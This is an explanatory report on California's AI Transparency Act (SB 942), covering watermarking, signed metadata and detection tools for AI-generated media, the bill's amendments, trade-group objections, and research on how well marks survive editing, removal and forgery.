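# California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942): the detection-tool mandate and the industry's feasibility objections

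## How AI-generated media can be marked, and the bill introduced in 2024

The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires companies that produce generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer the public a free tool that reads those marks. State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024. Technology trade associations objected that marking and detection were too unreliable to mandate, and the argument has continued since. The legislature delayed the law's start to 2 August 2026 and then rewrote it through a second Becker bill, SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. In the text on the bill-tracking site of CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, the "AI detection tool" of 2024 is now called a "disclosure verification tool". The law now covers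 providers of any size, rather than only those with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users, and no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label.

### Four ways to identify AI-generated content

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, repeats the Brookings Institution's list of four ways to identify AI-generated media: signed metadata, watermarks, a database of a provider's past outputs, and classifiers that estimate from the content alone whether it is AI-generated. None is foolproof, but they fail in different ways, and much of the dispute is about which method has which weakness.

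Metadata is information stored in a file alongside a picture or recording, such as the date a photograph was taken. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped to found, publishes an open standard that makes tampering evident. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes how it works. The provider's software writes a record, called a manifest, of which system made the file, when, and what edits followed. It computes a hash of the media, a short number that changes if even one byte does, adds the hash to the manifest, and signs the manifest with the provider's cryptographic key. A checker looks for a manifest, verifies that the signature comes from a certificate on a list of trusted signers, recomputes the hash, and compares it with the one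 in the manifest. If everything agrees, the file is an exact copy of what the provider signed.

The manifest is stored alongside the content rather than in it, so a screenshot does not preserve it, and some social media sites strip metadata on upload. A missing manifest proves nothing, because most files never had one. An attacker with a stolen certificate can also attach a false manifest, which will pass the check until someone reports the theft and the list of trusted signers is updated. Even a valid signature establishes only who made a claim about the file, so believing the claim requires trusting the signer.

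A watermark goes into the pixels or the sound itself. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google uses on its own AI-generated images. It has an encoder, which alters an image slightly to hide a message in it, and a decoder, which recovers the message without needing the original image for comparison. Training looks for the pair that solves

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x,c))),\,c\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(x,f(x,c)\big)\le\epsilon$$

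Here *x* is an image, *c* the hidden message, *f* the encoder and *g* the decoder. The term *τ* is a random everyday alteration, such as compression or resizing, and *ℓ* is a penalty for misreading the message. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference *d* between the original and marked images below a limit *ε*. The message should be invisible to people, and the decoder should still be able to read it after ordinary handling.

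The decoder produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the mark counts as present. A low threshold catches more damaged marks but also wrongly flags more unmarked pictures. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack can push a real mark's score below the threshold. Someone with unlimited access to a public decoder can query it repeatedly until they learn how to remove or imitate the mark, which engineers call an oracle attack. Watermarks can also be misused without any engineering. *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a person feeding a real photograph into a generator and getting it back unaltered except for the watermark, ready to pass off as fake.

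Watermarks also hold very little information. Each additional bit needs its own detectable trace, and all the traces must share the same small amount of change that people won't notice. Gowal and colleagues call this the trade-off between robustness, quality and payload, because a longer message is either easier to see or easier to destroy. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Giving each of ten billion items its own number takes 34 bits, whereas a company name, system version and timestamp in fifty characters of plain text take 400.

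A watermark usually carries an identifier, while the fuller record, called a manifest, sits in the provider's store. The checker uses the identifier to fetch the manifest, then compares hashes. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of metadata, watermark and database results and found only two routes to high confidence: an intact manifest attached to the file, or a watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. A cropped or recompressed copy fails the hash comparison even when its watermark survives, so the person checking learns where the picture probably came from but not how someone has altered it since. By June 2024 the bill let a hidden mark convey the required details through a link to a permanent web page. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a provider could repeat such a short link many times across an image, so that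 cropping would not destroy every copy.

A provider can also leave the content unaltered and store a hash of each output its system makes. When someone submits a file, the provider computes its hash and searches for a match. Because this method adds nothing to the file, there is no mark to strip. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, so saving the picture in another format defeats it. A perceptual hash, or fingerprint, is computed from a shrunken and simplified version of the picture, so it survives minor changes. But two different pictures can share a fingerprint, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches. Fingerprints can also link a file to a manifest, as watermarks do. C2PA calls both kinds of link "soft bindings", and *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tests the two under one protocol because a provenance service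 would deploy them together.

The Assembly staff thought that stored hashes, perhaps cryptographic ones, would let a provider identify its outputs quickly and easily. That was too optimistic for cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies, because pictures rarely circulate online unaltered. The staff did recognise that the method suits systems that exist entirely online. When a model runs on someone's own computer, the provider gets no record of its outputs.

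Unlike the other methods, a classifier can flag AI-generated media without cooperation from whoever made it, even if the system's developers neither mark nor record its output. The classifier's developers train a model on examples of synthetic and authentic media until it picks up statistical differences between them. Given a new file, it analyzes the pixels, sounds or words and returns a verdict or a probability. This result is a guess that can be wrong, because new generators stop producing the telltale patterns, attackers learn to disguise them, and some authentic work happens to have them. Young and colleagues point out that as a classifier improves, people trust it more, and its remaining mistakes do more harm.

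### Reading marks and guessing

Providers can use metadata, watermarks and databases of past outputs to recognise files made by their own systems. A positive result from a tool built on these methods is good evidence that the provider's system made the file, barring forgery. If the result is negative, the file could still be a photograph, another company's output, or the provider's own output with the mark removed. A classifier is meant to detect output from any AI system, which is a much broader task, and it has no mark to check for.

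The term "AI detection tool" is easy to misread because it is used in two ways. In SB 942, it means a tool for recognising a provider's own output. Young and colleagues use the same phrase for algorithms that look for AI media in general, and they expressly exclude algorithms that look for an embedded signature or watermark. Gowal and colleagues remark that establishing provenance is a materially different task from detecting AI content, which public discussion tends to focus on.

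Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that would support the bill only with amendments, asked in 2024 for the tool requirement to be removed. It cited a commercial text classifier that had judged sections of the United States Constitution likely to be AI-generated. The Assembly staff answered that the bill required providers to identify only their own systems' output, and that knowing exactly which mark to look for might let them succeed where general detectors fail. The Office of Senator Josh Becker, in *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, likewise described a tool that reads the disclosures in a provider's content. The bill's first full text was less clear about whether the tool would work this way.

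### From voluntary promises to the April 2024 text

Some of the largest providers had already promised much of what Becker wanted. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to develop robust provenance systems, watermarking or both for audio and visual content from their publicly available systems. The mark was to identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user. The companies also agreed to develop tools or APIs (interfaces that let other software call a service) to determine whether their own system had created a particular piece of content.

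The promise did not cover text, or content that people could readily tell from reality or that was designed to be recognisable as AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It applied only to systems that a company introduced after developing its watermarking, so each company could decide when the promise took effect. Still, eight months before the bill's first full text appeared, seven leading developers had agreed to build tools that recognise output from their own systems. That agreement counts against the claim that such tools are infeasible in principle.

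When Becker introduced SB 942 on 17 January 2024, the bill stated only an intent to help consumers tell whether generative AI had made a piece of content. An amendment on 20 March added the substantive provisions, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024). The amended text drew largely on a federal proposal, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, and the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on 16 April and passed it by 10 votes to 1. It applied to a "covered provider", then defined as a business whose generative AI system was publicly accessible in California and had averaged over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users in the preceding year.

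The bill would have required each covered provider to create a detection tool that anyone could use to check how much of a given piece of text, image, video, audio or multimedia content the provider's system had created. The tool would have had to be available on the provider's website and any mobile app, accept an upload or a web address, and support an API. The provider would not have been allowed to reveal who had generated the content or keep submissions longer than the law required.

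The bill required providers to put a clear, unavoidable label on AI-generated media and to record the tool's name and the date and time of creation in the file's metadata. Providers also had to add an imperceptible mark that machines could detect. Both the label and the mark had to be permanent or difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Later versions of the bill call the visible label a manifest disclosure and the hidden mark a latent disclosure. A company that licensed its system to others had to forbid them by contract to remove the disclosures, and cut off their access if it had reason to believe they had done so.

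The state's Department of Technology would have run a public registry of providers with links to their detection tools, and could have charged a fee for it. Only the Attorney General could have sued. The penalty would have been $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, so a breach lasting a year would have cost $1,825,000.

The bill as first heard treated text somewhat inconsistently. It required visible labels on text but no imperceptible mark, yet the detection tool had to handle text as well as other media. Signed metadata would have helped little, because C2PA's standard works for text only inside formats that can hold metadata, such as PDF. Once someone had copied a paragraph and deleted its label, the provider would have had to identify the text by using a classifier or checking a database of past outputs. Oakland Privacy's worry therefore had some basis for text, whether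 or not it also applied to a tool that reads marks in images.

### Becker's reasons and the three-step plan

Becker presented the bill as a response to deception, including deepfake pornography and fabricated political messages. He argued that industry should be responsible for labelling AI content and building tools to identify it, especially where no visible label appears. He accepted that watermarking would not prevent every abuse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited cases from the preceding months: robocalls in a voice resembling President Biden's that told New Hampshire voters to skip the presidential primary, sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift, and students who made nude images of classmates. It also raised the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine recordings as fakes once everyone knows fakes are easy to make.

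Marking AI-generated content addresses some of these harms better than others. The law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, so it did not reach a student using a small app or an open-source model at home. Marking synthetic content also does little for a person whose genuine recording someone calls a fake, because that person needs evidence that the recording is real.

In June 2024, Assembly staff wrote that three steps could, in theory, solve the problem of authenticating content: labeling everything that generative AI produces "fake", labeling everything that cameras and other recorders produce "real", and making social media platforms display the labels prominently. SB 942 was the first step. AB 3211, a competing bill that year by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, was an attempt at all three.

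The first step is much less useful without the others. Unless cameras sign their pictures, an unmarked picture could be real or AI-generated. A hidden mark that platforms don't show helps only people who think to check the file and happen to try the right company's tool. The second step was the hardest to carry out in full, and a camera's signature can show only that a device recorded a scene, not that the scene was what it seemed. AB 853 added duties for platforms and camera makers in 2025. By June 2026, the staff's aim for the second step was to label "a significant portion" of real content, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

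## The industry's objections and the law signed in September 2024

Four trade associations jointly opposed SB 942: TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. TechNet (2024) sent their first joint letter on 9 April, a week before the bill's first hearing. The coalition agreed with Becker's aim, and many of its member companies were building provenance and watermarking systems themselves. But it objected that California would require technology that did not yet work well enough. The legislature amended the bill five more times between May and August, and the coalition then withdrew its opposition.

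### The coalition's objections

The coalition's most specific objection was that no program could watermark text, so nobody could comply with the bill's requirement to do it. The March 2024 version did not quite require this, since it applied the visible label and detection tool to text but not the imperceptible mark. The staff of the Senate Governmental Organization Committee, which heard the bill on 23 April, largely agreed with the coalition. They wrote in their analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, that text, unlike pixels or sound, cannot carry an embedded mark without becoming harder to read. They suggested instead requiring a notice where people receive the text, for instance in a platform's interface. Becker's published reply to the coalition did not mention text, but later amendments removed text from the bill's duties.

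The coalition also argued that watermarks were easy to break. It said researchers at the University of Maryland had defeated every watermarking method then available, and that cropping an image or taking a screenshot could defeat some of them. It was more worried that the same researchers had added fake watermarks to images, because this would lead a checker to mistake a real picture for an AI-generated one. Becker replied that these weaknesses were no reason to abandon transparency. He said watermarks would still give "a measure of protection" and the bill recognised that the safeguards would have to change as attackers found new methods.

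The bill's wording supports Becker on removal. Since March it had required marks to be permanent or difficult to remove only "to the extent technically feasible". A provider whose mark failed against an attack that nobody knew how to resist would have had a good defence. The coalition had a valid objection about forgery, which no amendment addressed. The bill did not penalise people who added false marks, and it required the tool to output whatever provenance data it found about the system, with no duty to check that the data was genuine. Becker's remark about updating the safeguards became less true as the bill advanced. The March version required the Department of Technology to review the disclosure rules every two years and recommend changes, but the 20 June amendments deleted that review.

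The coalition also objected that nobody could reliably detect content made with a different company's AI tools. That may well have been true, but from March onward the bill required the detection tool to determine only whether the provider's own system had made the content. The coalition presented the objection as a comment on the bill's "standards for large online platforms", but SB 942 had no such standards. AB 3211, the competing bill by Buffy Wicks, did, and the subject line of the coalition's April letter listed Wicks as the author of SB 942. The coalition may have reused a passage about her bill.

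The coalition still repeated the objection in July, but conceded that a provider could "reliably" watermark first-party content, meaning content that someone makes with the provider's tools and then posts on the provider's own platform. That is hard to reconcile with its other claim, that watermarking was "incredibly unreliable", because the bill covered only content from the provider's own system. A real difficulty remains, since people would also submit pictures that had passed through other companies' sites, which might have stripped the metadata or compressed the file, and the provider's mark might not survive. But the bill did not require the provider to recognise a competitor's output.

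Finally, the coalition wanted California to wait for the federal government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had told the Department of Commerce to identify standards and techniques for authenticating content, labelling it and detecting synthetic media. The coalition argued that "science-backed" national standards would be better than a state-by-state approach. The legislative analyses contain no answer from Becker. The staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee saw no conflict, and expected the federal guidance to help providers comply with the state law. The bill named no technique, and from 20 June it required hidden marks to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", so providers could have adopted a federal standard once the industry accepted it. Becker could not have met the preference for one national rule over many state ones by redrafting the bill,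 because that preference was about who should regulate.

### Oakland Privacy's complaint about the tool

Oakland Privacy, the advocacy group that had asked for the tool requirement to be removed, supported the labels but thought existing detection tools were too inaccurate for the state to appear to endorse. It cited the classifier that had flagged the Constitution, and pointed out that such tools look for predictable wording, repetition and inconsistent verb tenses, which are also signs of clumsy human writing. It expected the tools to wrongly flag many people writing in a second language.

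In his reply, Becker addressed the failures of existing detection tools and the weaknesses of watermarks together, and conceded both. He could have conceded less, since all of Oakland Privacy's examples concerned text classifiers rather than tools that read a provider's own marks. The group's complaint was relevant only while the bill still required the tool to handle text.

By 2 July the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff listed Oakland Privacy as a supporter. In a passage about labels, quoted in the Assembly's August floor analyses, the group called the bill's lack of technical detail understandable and perhaps even desirable, since no method was perfect. The detection tool stayed in the bill, and the analyses do not explain why Oakland Privacy came to accept it.

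### What changed between March and August 2024

The table compares the first full version of the bill with the last one.

| Provision | Version of 20 March | Version of 23 August | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State registry of tools | Required, with a possible fee | None | 16 May |
| Visible label | Mandatory | The user's choice | 20 June |
| Text | Needs a visible label; tool must handle it | No marking or detection duty | 20 June and 19 August |
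| Contents of the hidden mark | Not specified | Four items, where feasible and reasonable | 20 June, 19 and 23 August |
| Detection tool | Provider must create it | Provider must make it available | 23 August |
| Access to the tool | Public | Public, with reasonable security limits | 23 August |
| Licensee disables the marks | Provider must end access | Provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours | 20 June (72 hours) and 23 August (96 hours) |
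| Who can sue providers | Attorney General | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsel | 3 July |
| Operative date | None given | 1 January 2026 | 19 August |

The coalition had called the registry redundant because providers already had to publish their tools. The Department of Technology had estimated that its work under the bill would cost about $1.6 million in the first year and $3 million a year after that. The Senate Appropriations Committee struck the registry on 16 May. This removed the only official list of tools, so a person with a suspicious picture would have to work out which companies' tools to try. In TechNet's *Floor Alert CA SB 942 Oppose as amended* (2024), which addressed the May version, the coalition still described the bill as creating a registry.

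The largest rewrite, on 20 June, made the visible label optional for users. *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office the day after the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's vote, still described visible labels as a requirement. The rewrite also removed "text" from the lists of covered content but kept "other digital content", which the committee's staff had warned could be read as including text. The 19 August amendments deleted that phrase, making it clear that the bill did not cover text.

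Some of the changes made the bill stricter. The June version required hidden marks to be "extraordinarily" difficult to remove, instead of only "difficult". The July version allowed city attorneys and county counsel, not just the Attorney General, to sue, and let winning plaintiffs recover their legal costs. The rule on licensees gained a deadline but was also loosened, so that it applied only when the provider knew that a licensee had disabled the marks. Previously, having reason to believe it was enough.

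The August amendments mostly favoured the industry. The coalition had moved from outright opposition, which TechNet (2024) still expressed in a letter of 11 June, to "oppose unless amended", and had proposed adding a technical feasibility standard. The bill already had such a standard for the marks' durability. On 19 August the legislature added one for the information in the hidden mark, and on 23 August it added "and reasonable" to that standard. The same day it replaced "create" with "make available", which presumably let a provider license a detection tool or adopt a shared one instead of building its own.

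On 24 August the coalition declared itself neutral. In its letter, TechNet's *SB 942 AI Transparency Act Removing Opposition* (2024), it credited the amendments and the later start with easing its concerns about feasibility and about the "integrity" of members' AI systems. It no longer said the requirements were impossible, but it still expected compliance to take significant investment "and in some cases innovation". The Assembly's analysis of the 23 August version still lists the coalition as opposed unless amended, while the Senate's analysis of 28 August lists no opposition. The letter shows that the Senate's analysis was current.

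The bill passed easily. The Senate approved it 32 to 1 on 21 May, with Senator Scott Wilk casting the only vote against it, as he had in two committees. Three Assembly committees then approved it 8 to 0, 9 to 1 and 11 to 0. The full Assembly passed it 73 to 0 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 35 to 2 the next day. Governor Newsom signed it on 19 September.

### What the 2024 law required

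The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), as signed, applied to any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a GenAI system that was publicly accessible in California and had over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. The March version had averaged users over twelve months, but the signed law had no averaging period, so it was unclear whether a company whose traffic went above and below a million would be covered only in some months. The law exempted products that offered only non-user-generated video games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences. Assembly staff explained that the earlier wording might have covered harmless uses, such as a game that makes avatars for its players.

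The definition of a GenAI system included systems that generate text, although every duty concerned images, video, audio or a combination of them. A text-only chatbot with two million monthly users therefore met the definition but would have had nothing to mark. Read literally, the law still required its provider to offer a free tool for checking whether the chatbot had made a picture or recording, even though the answer would always be no. Probably nobody wanted this result, but the law had no exception to prevent it.

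The law required the detection tool to be free and open to the public. Users had to be able to upload a file or give a web address, and other software had to be able to call the tool through an API. The tool had to let users assess whether the provider's system had created or altered the content. It also had to output any "system provenance data" it found, meaning information about the system or the content's authenticity that could not reasonably be tied to a particular user, but it could not output personal provenance data. The law set no accuracy target, so a tool that missed many damaged marks could still have complied.

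Providers also had to collect feedback on how well the tool worked. They did not have to try to improve the tool, but if they did, they had to use the relevant feedback. They could not collect or keep personal information from the tool's users, except contact details from people who gave feedback and agreed to be contacted. They could use those details only to evaluate and improve the tool. Providers could not keep submitted files for longer than compliance required, and they could not keep any personal provenance data from the files.

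These privacy rules fit poorly with the security limits that the legislature added on 23 August. Those limits let a provider reasonably restrict access to the tool in response to "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its GenAI system". One plausible risk is an oracle attack on the watermark, in which the attacker queries the tool repeatedly. A provider would normally check IP addresses to stop the attacker, but California's definition of personal information includes them. It is also uncertain whether an attack on the watermark counts as a risk to the GenAI system, which is separate software in many designs.

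The hidden mark, or latent disclosure, was mandatory. It had to convey four things, directly or through a link to a permanent website: the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date when the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. The provider had to include these only to the extent technically feasible and reasonable, and had to make the mark permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove only to the extent technically feasible. The law also required, without any such qualifier, that the provider's own tool be able to detect the mark and that the mark follow widely accepted industry standards.

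The law was less clear about real photographs retouched with AI. The visible label and the detection tool covered content that the system had "created or altered". The duty to add a hidden mark covered only content "created by" the system, yet the mark had to identify the system that "created or altered" the content. A provider could have cited "created by" to justify marking only fully synthetic images, while a prosecutor could have cited "created or altered" to argue that retouched photographs also needed the mark.

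A provider that licensed its system to another company had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system capable of adding hidden marks. If the provider learned that the licensee had removed this capability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The law did not require providers to monitor their licensees. Assembly staff called this a relatively light touch. They explained that anyone may change open-source software, so a rule that nobody could remove the marking function would, in their view, have been incompatible with it.

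### A worked example

Suppose a company's image generator has three million monthly users. On 10 August 2026, eight days after the 2024 law's delayed duties took effect, a user asks the generator for a picture of a collapsed bridge. The company offers a visible label, and the user declines. The company must still add a hidden mark, which it does in two ways. It attaches signed metadata containing the four required items, and it embeds a watermark in the pixels with a short code that leads to a stored copy of the same items.

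The user crops the picture, adds a caption and posts it on a social media site, which strips the metadata. Someone who doubts the picture pastes its web address into the company's tool. The tool finds no metadata, but it detects the watermark, looks up the code and shows the company's name, the system's version and the time of creation. It cannot show who the user was. The law also requires a unique identifier in the mark, but if the company's logs link that identifier to an account, it may count as personal provenance data, which the tool is not allowed to display.

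The person checking now knows which system made the picture, but not that someone has cropped it and written the caption. The 20 June version would have required the tool to show which parts of the content the system had created or altered, but the 19 August amendments removed this requirement. If the user had edited the picture more heavily, the tool might have missed the watermark, and the person checking might have taken the empty result as a sign that the bridge had really collapsed. The company would not necessarily have broken the law, provided that its mark was as durable as was feasible. Another company's tool would also have found nothing, even though it was working correctly.

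### Penalties under the 2024 law

Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue. The penalty was still $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. If the company in the example had failed to offer a tool for 30 days, it would have owed $150,000 (30 × $5,000), plus the plaintiff's reasonable legal costs. A licensee that kept using a system after losing its licence faced a court order and legal costs, but not the $5,000 penalty.

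*California Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes the penalty as "up to" $5,000 a day, but the law fixed it at $5,000. The summary also describes the hidden mark as the user's choice, but the law required providers to include it.

The law did not define what counted as one violation. A provider that had no detection tool and also left out the hidden marks for 30 days might have owed $150,000 if each day was one violation, or $300,000 if each breached duty counted separately each day. A provider whose system made 100,000 unmarked images in one day could have owed $5,000 if violations were counted by day, or $500 million if they were counted by image. The staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee assumed a daily count, which best fits the law's sentence about each day. Under that count, the penalty would not have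 risen with the number of unmarked images made in a day.

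## What tests show about marks and detection tools

The 2024 law required hidden marks to be as durable as was technically feasible, so providers' obligations depended partly on what the technology could achieve. In April 2024, the trade associations called watermarks unreliable, citing mainly research from the University of Maryland.

### The University of Maryland study

The coalition's description fits a 2023 study by Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*. They marked 100 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, with several published watermarks. They then altered the pictures to defeat the marks and measured how well each detector still worked. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the detector scores a random marked picture above a random unmarked one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

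Small alterations to pictures lowered detection scores below 0.65 for some of the marks that change a picture only slightly. TreeRing, which changes pictures more, withstood those alterations, but a different attack lowered its score to 0.14, meaning its detector usually ranked unmarked pictures above marked ones. StegaStamp was harder to defeat, because reducing its detector to guessing took changes that could visibly damage the picture.

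The researchers also proved a limit for subtle marks. Write *e*₀ for the share of marked pictures that the detector misses and *e*₁ for the share of unmarked pictures that it wrongly flags, both measured after the attacker's alteration. Then

$$e_0+e_1\ \ge\ 1-\operatorname{erf}(kW)$$

Here *W* is the distance between marked and unmarked pictures as groups, *k* shrinks as the alteration gets stronger, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. If *kW* is 0.5, the rates of false flags and missed marks must add up to at least 48%. An operator who tolerates 1% false flags would miss at least 47% of the marks. A stronger, more noticeable watermark increases *W* and lowers this minimum combined error rate.

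Saberi and colleagues also made detectors flag unmarked pictures as marked, without inside knowledge of the watermarking systems. All the methods they tested did worse under this attack, though RivaGAN resisted it better than the others.

The coalition's claim that the researchers had defeated every available method overstated the result. The study covered a handful of image watermarks and none for text, audio or video. It did not test SynthID, which Google had announced in August 2023. Saberi and colleagues called designing a robust watermark "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task" and thought watermarking was becoming a more sensible choice than classifiers. The coalition was right that attackers could both remove and forge marks, but the study is now three years old and cannot establish how well later watermarks work.

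### Text can carry a mark, but the mark is fragile

The coalition's claim that no program could watermark text was already wrong in April 2024, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues had published a method in 2023. Google DeepMind announced its own method on 14 May 2024 in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described that method in *Nature* in October, by which time Google was using it in its Gemini chatbot. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced a version that any developer could use.

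A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and picks each at random from the likely candidates. SynthID-Text draws a batch of candidates and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, a secret key and the four preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate. The higher score wins, and ties are random. The detector, which needs the key but not the language model, averages the scores over the whole passage:

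$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$$

To mark text, the model picks each token through a tournament in which candidate tokens compete in rounds and the higher score wins each match. A token's score in each round is 0 or 1 and depends on a random seed computed from the key and the preceding tokens. The detector averages these scores across all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. When two different candidates meet, at least one has a score of 1 three times out of four, so the winners of such matches average 0.75. But when the model is almost certain of the next word, both candidates are usually the same, and the tournament can't raise the score. Predictable text therefore carries a weak mark, and short text gives the detector few scores to average.

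Google tested whether an embedded mark makes text harder to read, as the staff of the Senate Governmental Organization Committee had believed. It compared user ratings of about 20 million live Gemini responses, some marked and some not. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Edits and paraphrasing weaken the mark, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge, and this is its main weakness. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own text watermark. When OpenAI sets the detector to flag no more than 1% of unmarked text, it catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but that falls to 17% once someone has changed a quarter of the words.

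Other researchers' tests of SynthID-Text have produced widely different results. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), Tamim and Khan found that the mark disappeared in 58 of 59 paraphrases of texts that the detector had recognised. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues in which detection fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. In *Vaporizer* (2026), by contrast, the most effective alteration removed the mark from 14% of texts.

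Tamim and Khan's result is weaker than it looks. They used an open-source copy of SynthID-Text rather than Google's system, and their detector recognised only 6 of 30 unaltered marked texts, returning "uncertain" for the other 24. All 59 paraphrases must therefore come from the six detected texts. A different threshold might have produced a much better detection rate, though probably with more false flags. The tool already flagged 5.4% of the paraphrased human-written texts.

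The paper also presents its results as a test of SB 942's durability requirement, but that requirement did not apply to text in the signed law. The results would have mattered more for the bill's first full version, which required the detection tool to handle text. The coalition was wrong to say that nobody could mark text, but it had good reason to want text out of the bill.

Unlike SB 942, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text as well as on images, audio and video. It began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as SB 942's duties. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarks and their detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", but the company is introducing them in the EU.

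### Damage, removal and forgery in other media

Marks on images, audio and video can fail in three ways: ordinary handling destroys them, someone deliberately removes them, or someone puts a false mark on genuine content. A mark that does well against one of these may do badly against another.

Metadata is the mark most easily damaged by ordinary handling. Taking a screenshot of a file, uploading it, resizing it or changing its format can break the metadata, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

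Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of Google's image watermark that it offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 everyday changes, including compression, rotation, filters and added text, and set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The detector found 99.98% of the marks. On the same test, detection rates for seven watermarks from other developers ranged from about 66% to 91%. Almost all of the marks were readable before the changes, so the differences come from how well the marks survived them.

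| Image watermark | Marks found after 30 everyday changes | Marks found after geometric changes only | Marks found after combined changes at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.98% | 98% |
| WAM | 91% | 84% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 68% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 25–26% | 27–28% |

StegaStamp's poor result on geometric changes is consistent with the coalition's remark that cropping or resizing could defeat some marks. StegaStamp had resisted the Maryland researchers' attacks better than the other marks, so resistance to deliberate removal does not show that a mark will survive everyday handling. SynthID-O's figures are strong evidence that a durable image mark is feasible, though Google chose the changes and ran the test itself.

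Detecting a mark is also easier than reading the message in it. After the harshest combined changes, the decoder read 89.46% of the 136 bits in SynthID-O's message correctly, and got about 14 wrong. Unless the provider builds in enough repetition to correct such errors, its tool could identify the picture as the provider's own but fail to look up which version of the system made it, or when. The 2024 law called for the mark to convey both.

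Google's 99.98% figure does not cover deliberate removal. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, so they aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out in large numbers by people without access to the software's internals. That is also a sensible goal for a law, because a mark that a skilled attacker can remove from one picture may still identify millions of pictures whose makers never try to remove it.

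To prevent forgery, Google trains its encoder to tie each mark to its picture, so that copying the mark to another picture should fail. Gowal and colleagues also suggest accepting a mark only if the picture matches a fingerprint in the provider's database of past outputs. An attacker would then have to defeat both checks. But storing fingerprints costs money, and chance matches become more common as the database grows, so a provider would eventually have to delete old entries. The second check would then reject genuine marks on the pictures whose entries were deleted.

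There is less evidence on audio and video watermarks. Gowal and colleagues expect their conclusions to apply to other media, but their measurements are for images, and they describe the research on audio and video as sparse.

### What the public can check

Several large providers have introduced text watermarks and signed metadata in response to the EU rules, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). Arkolith's *Claude Text Watermarks Move AI Compliance Into Copy-Paste* reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking by the end of July. Signing is only a promise, so that number does not show what share of AI-generated media carries a mark. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the code treats no single technique as reliable enough.

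OpenAI opened a public verification tool for images in May 2026. It added audio support and an API on 31 July, two days before California's duties began. Anthropic has a free checker for files and a separate text detector that only selected organisations can use, both described in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Google's verification service for SynthID images was open to "trusted testers" in October 2025.

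| Tool, late 2026 | Accepts | Open to | Looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI verification tool | Images and supported audio | Everyone | OpenAI's SynthID watermark or signed metadata |
| Anthropic Content Checker | Files | Everyone | Signed metadata issued by Claude |
| Anthropic text detector | Text | Regulators, media, researchers and other approved organisations | Claude's text watermark |
| OpenAI text detector | Text | Researchers first | OpenAI's text watermark |

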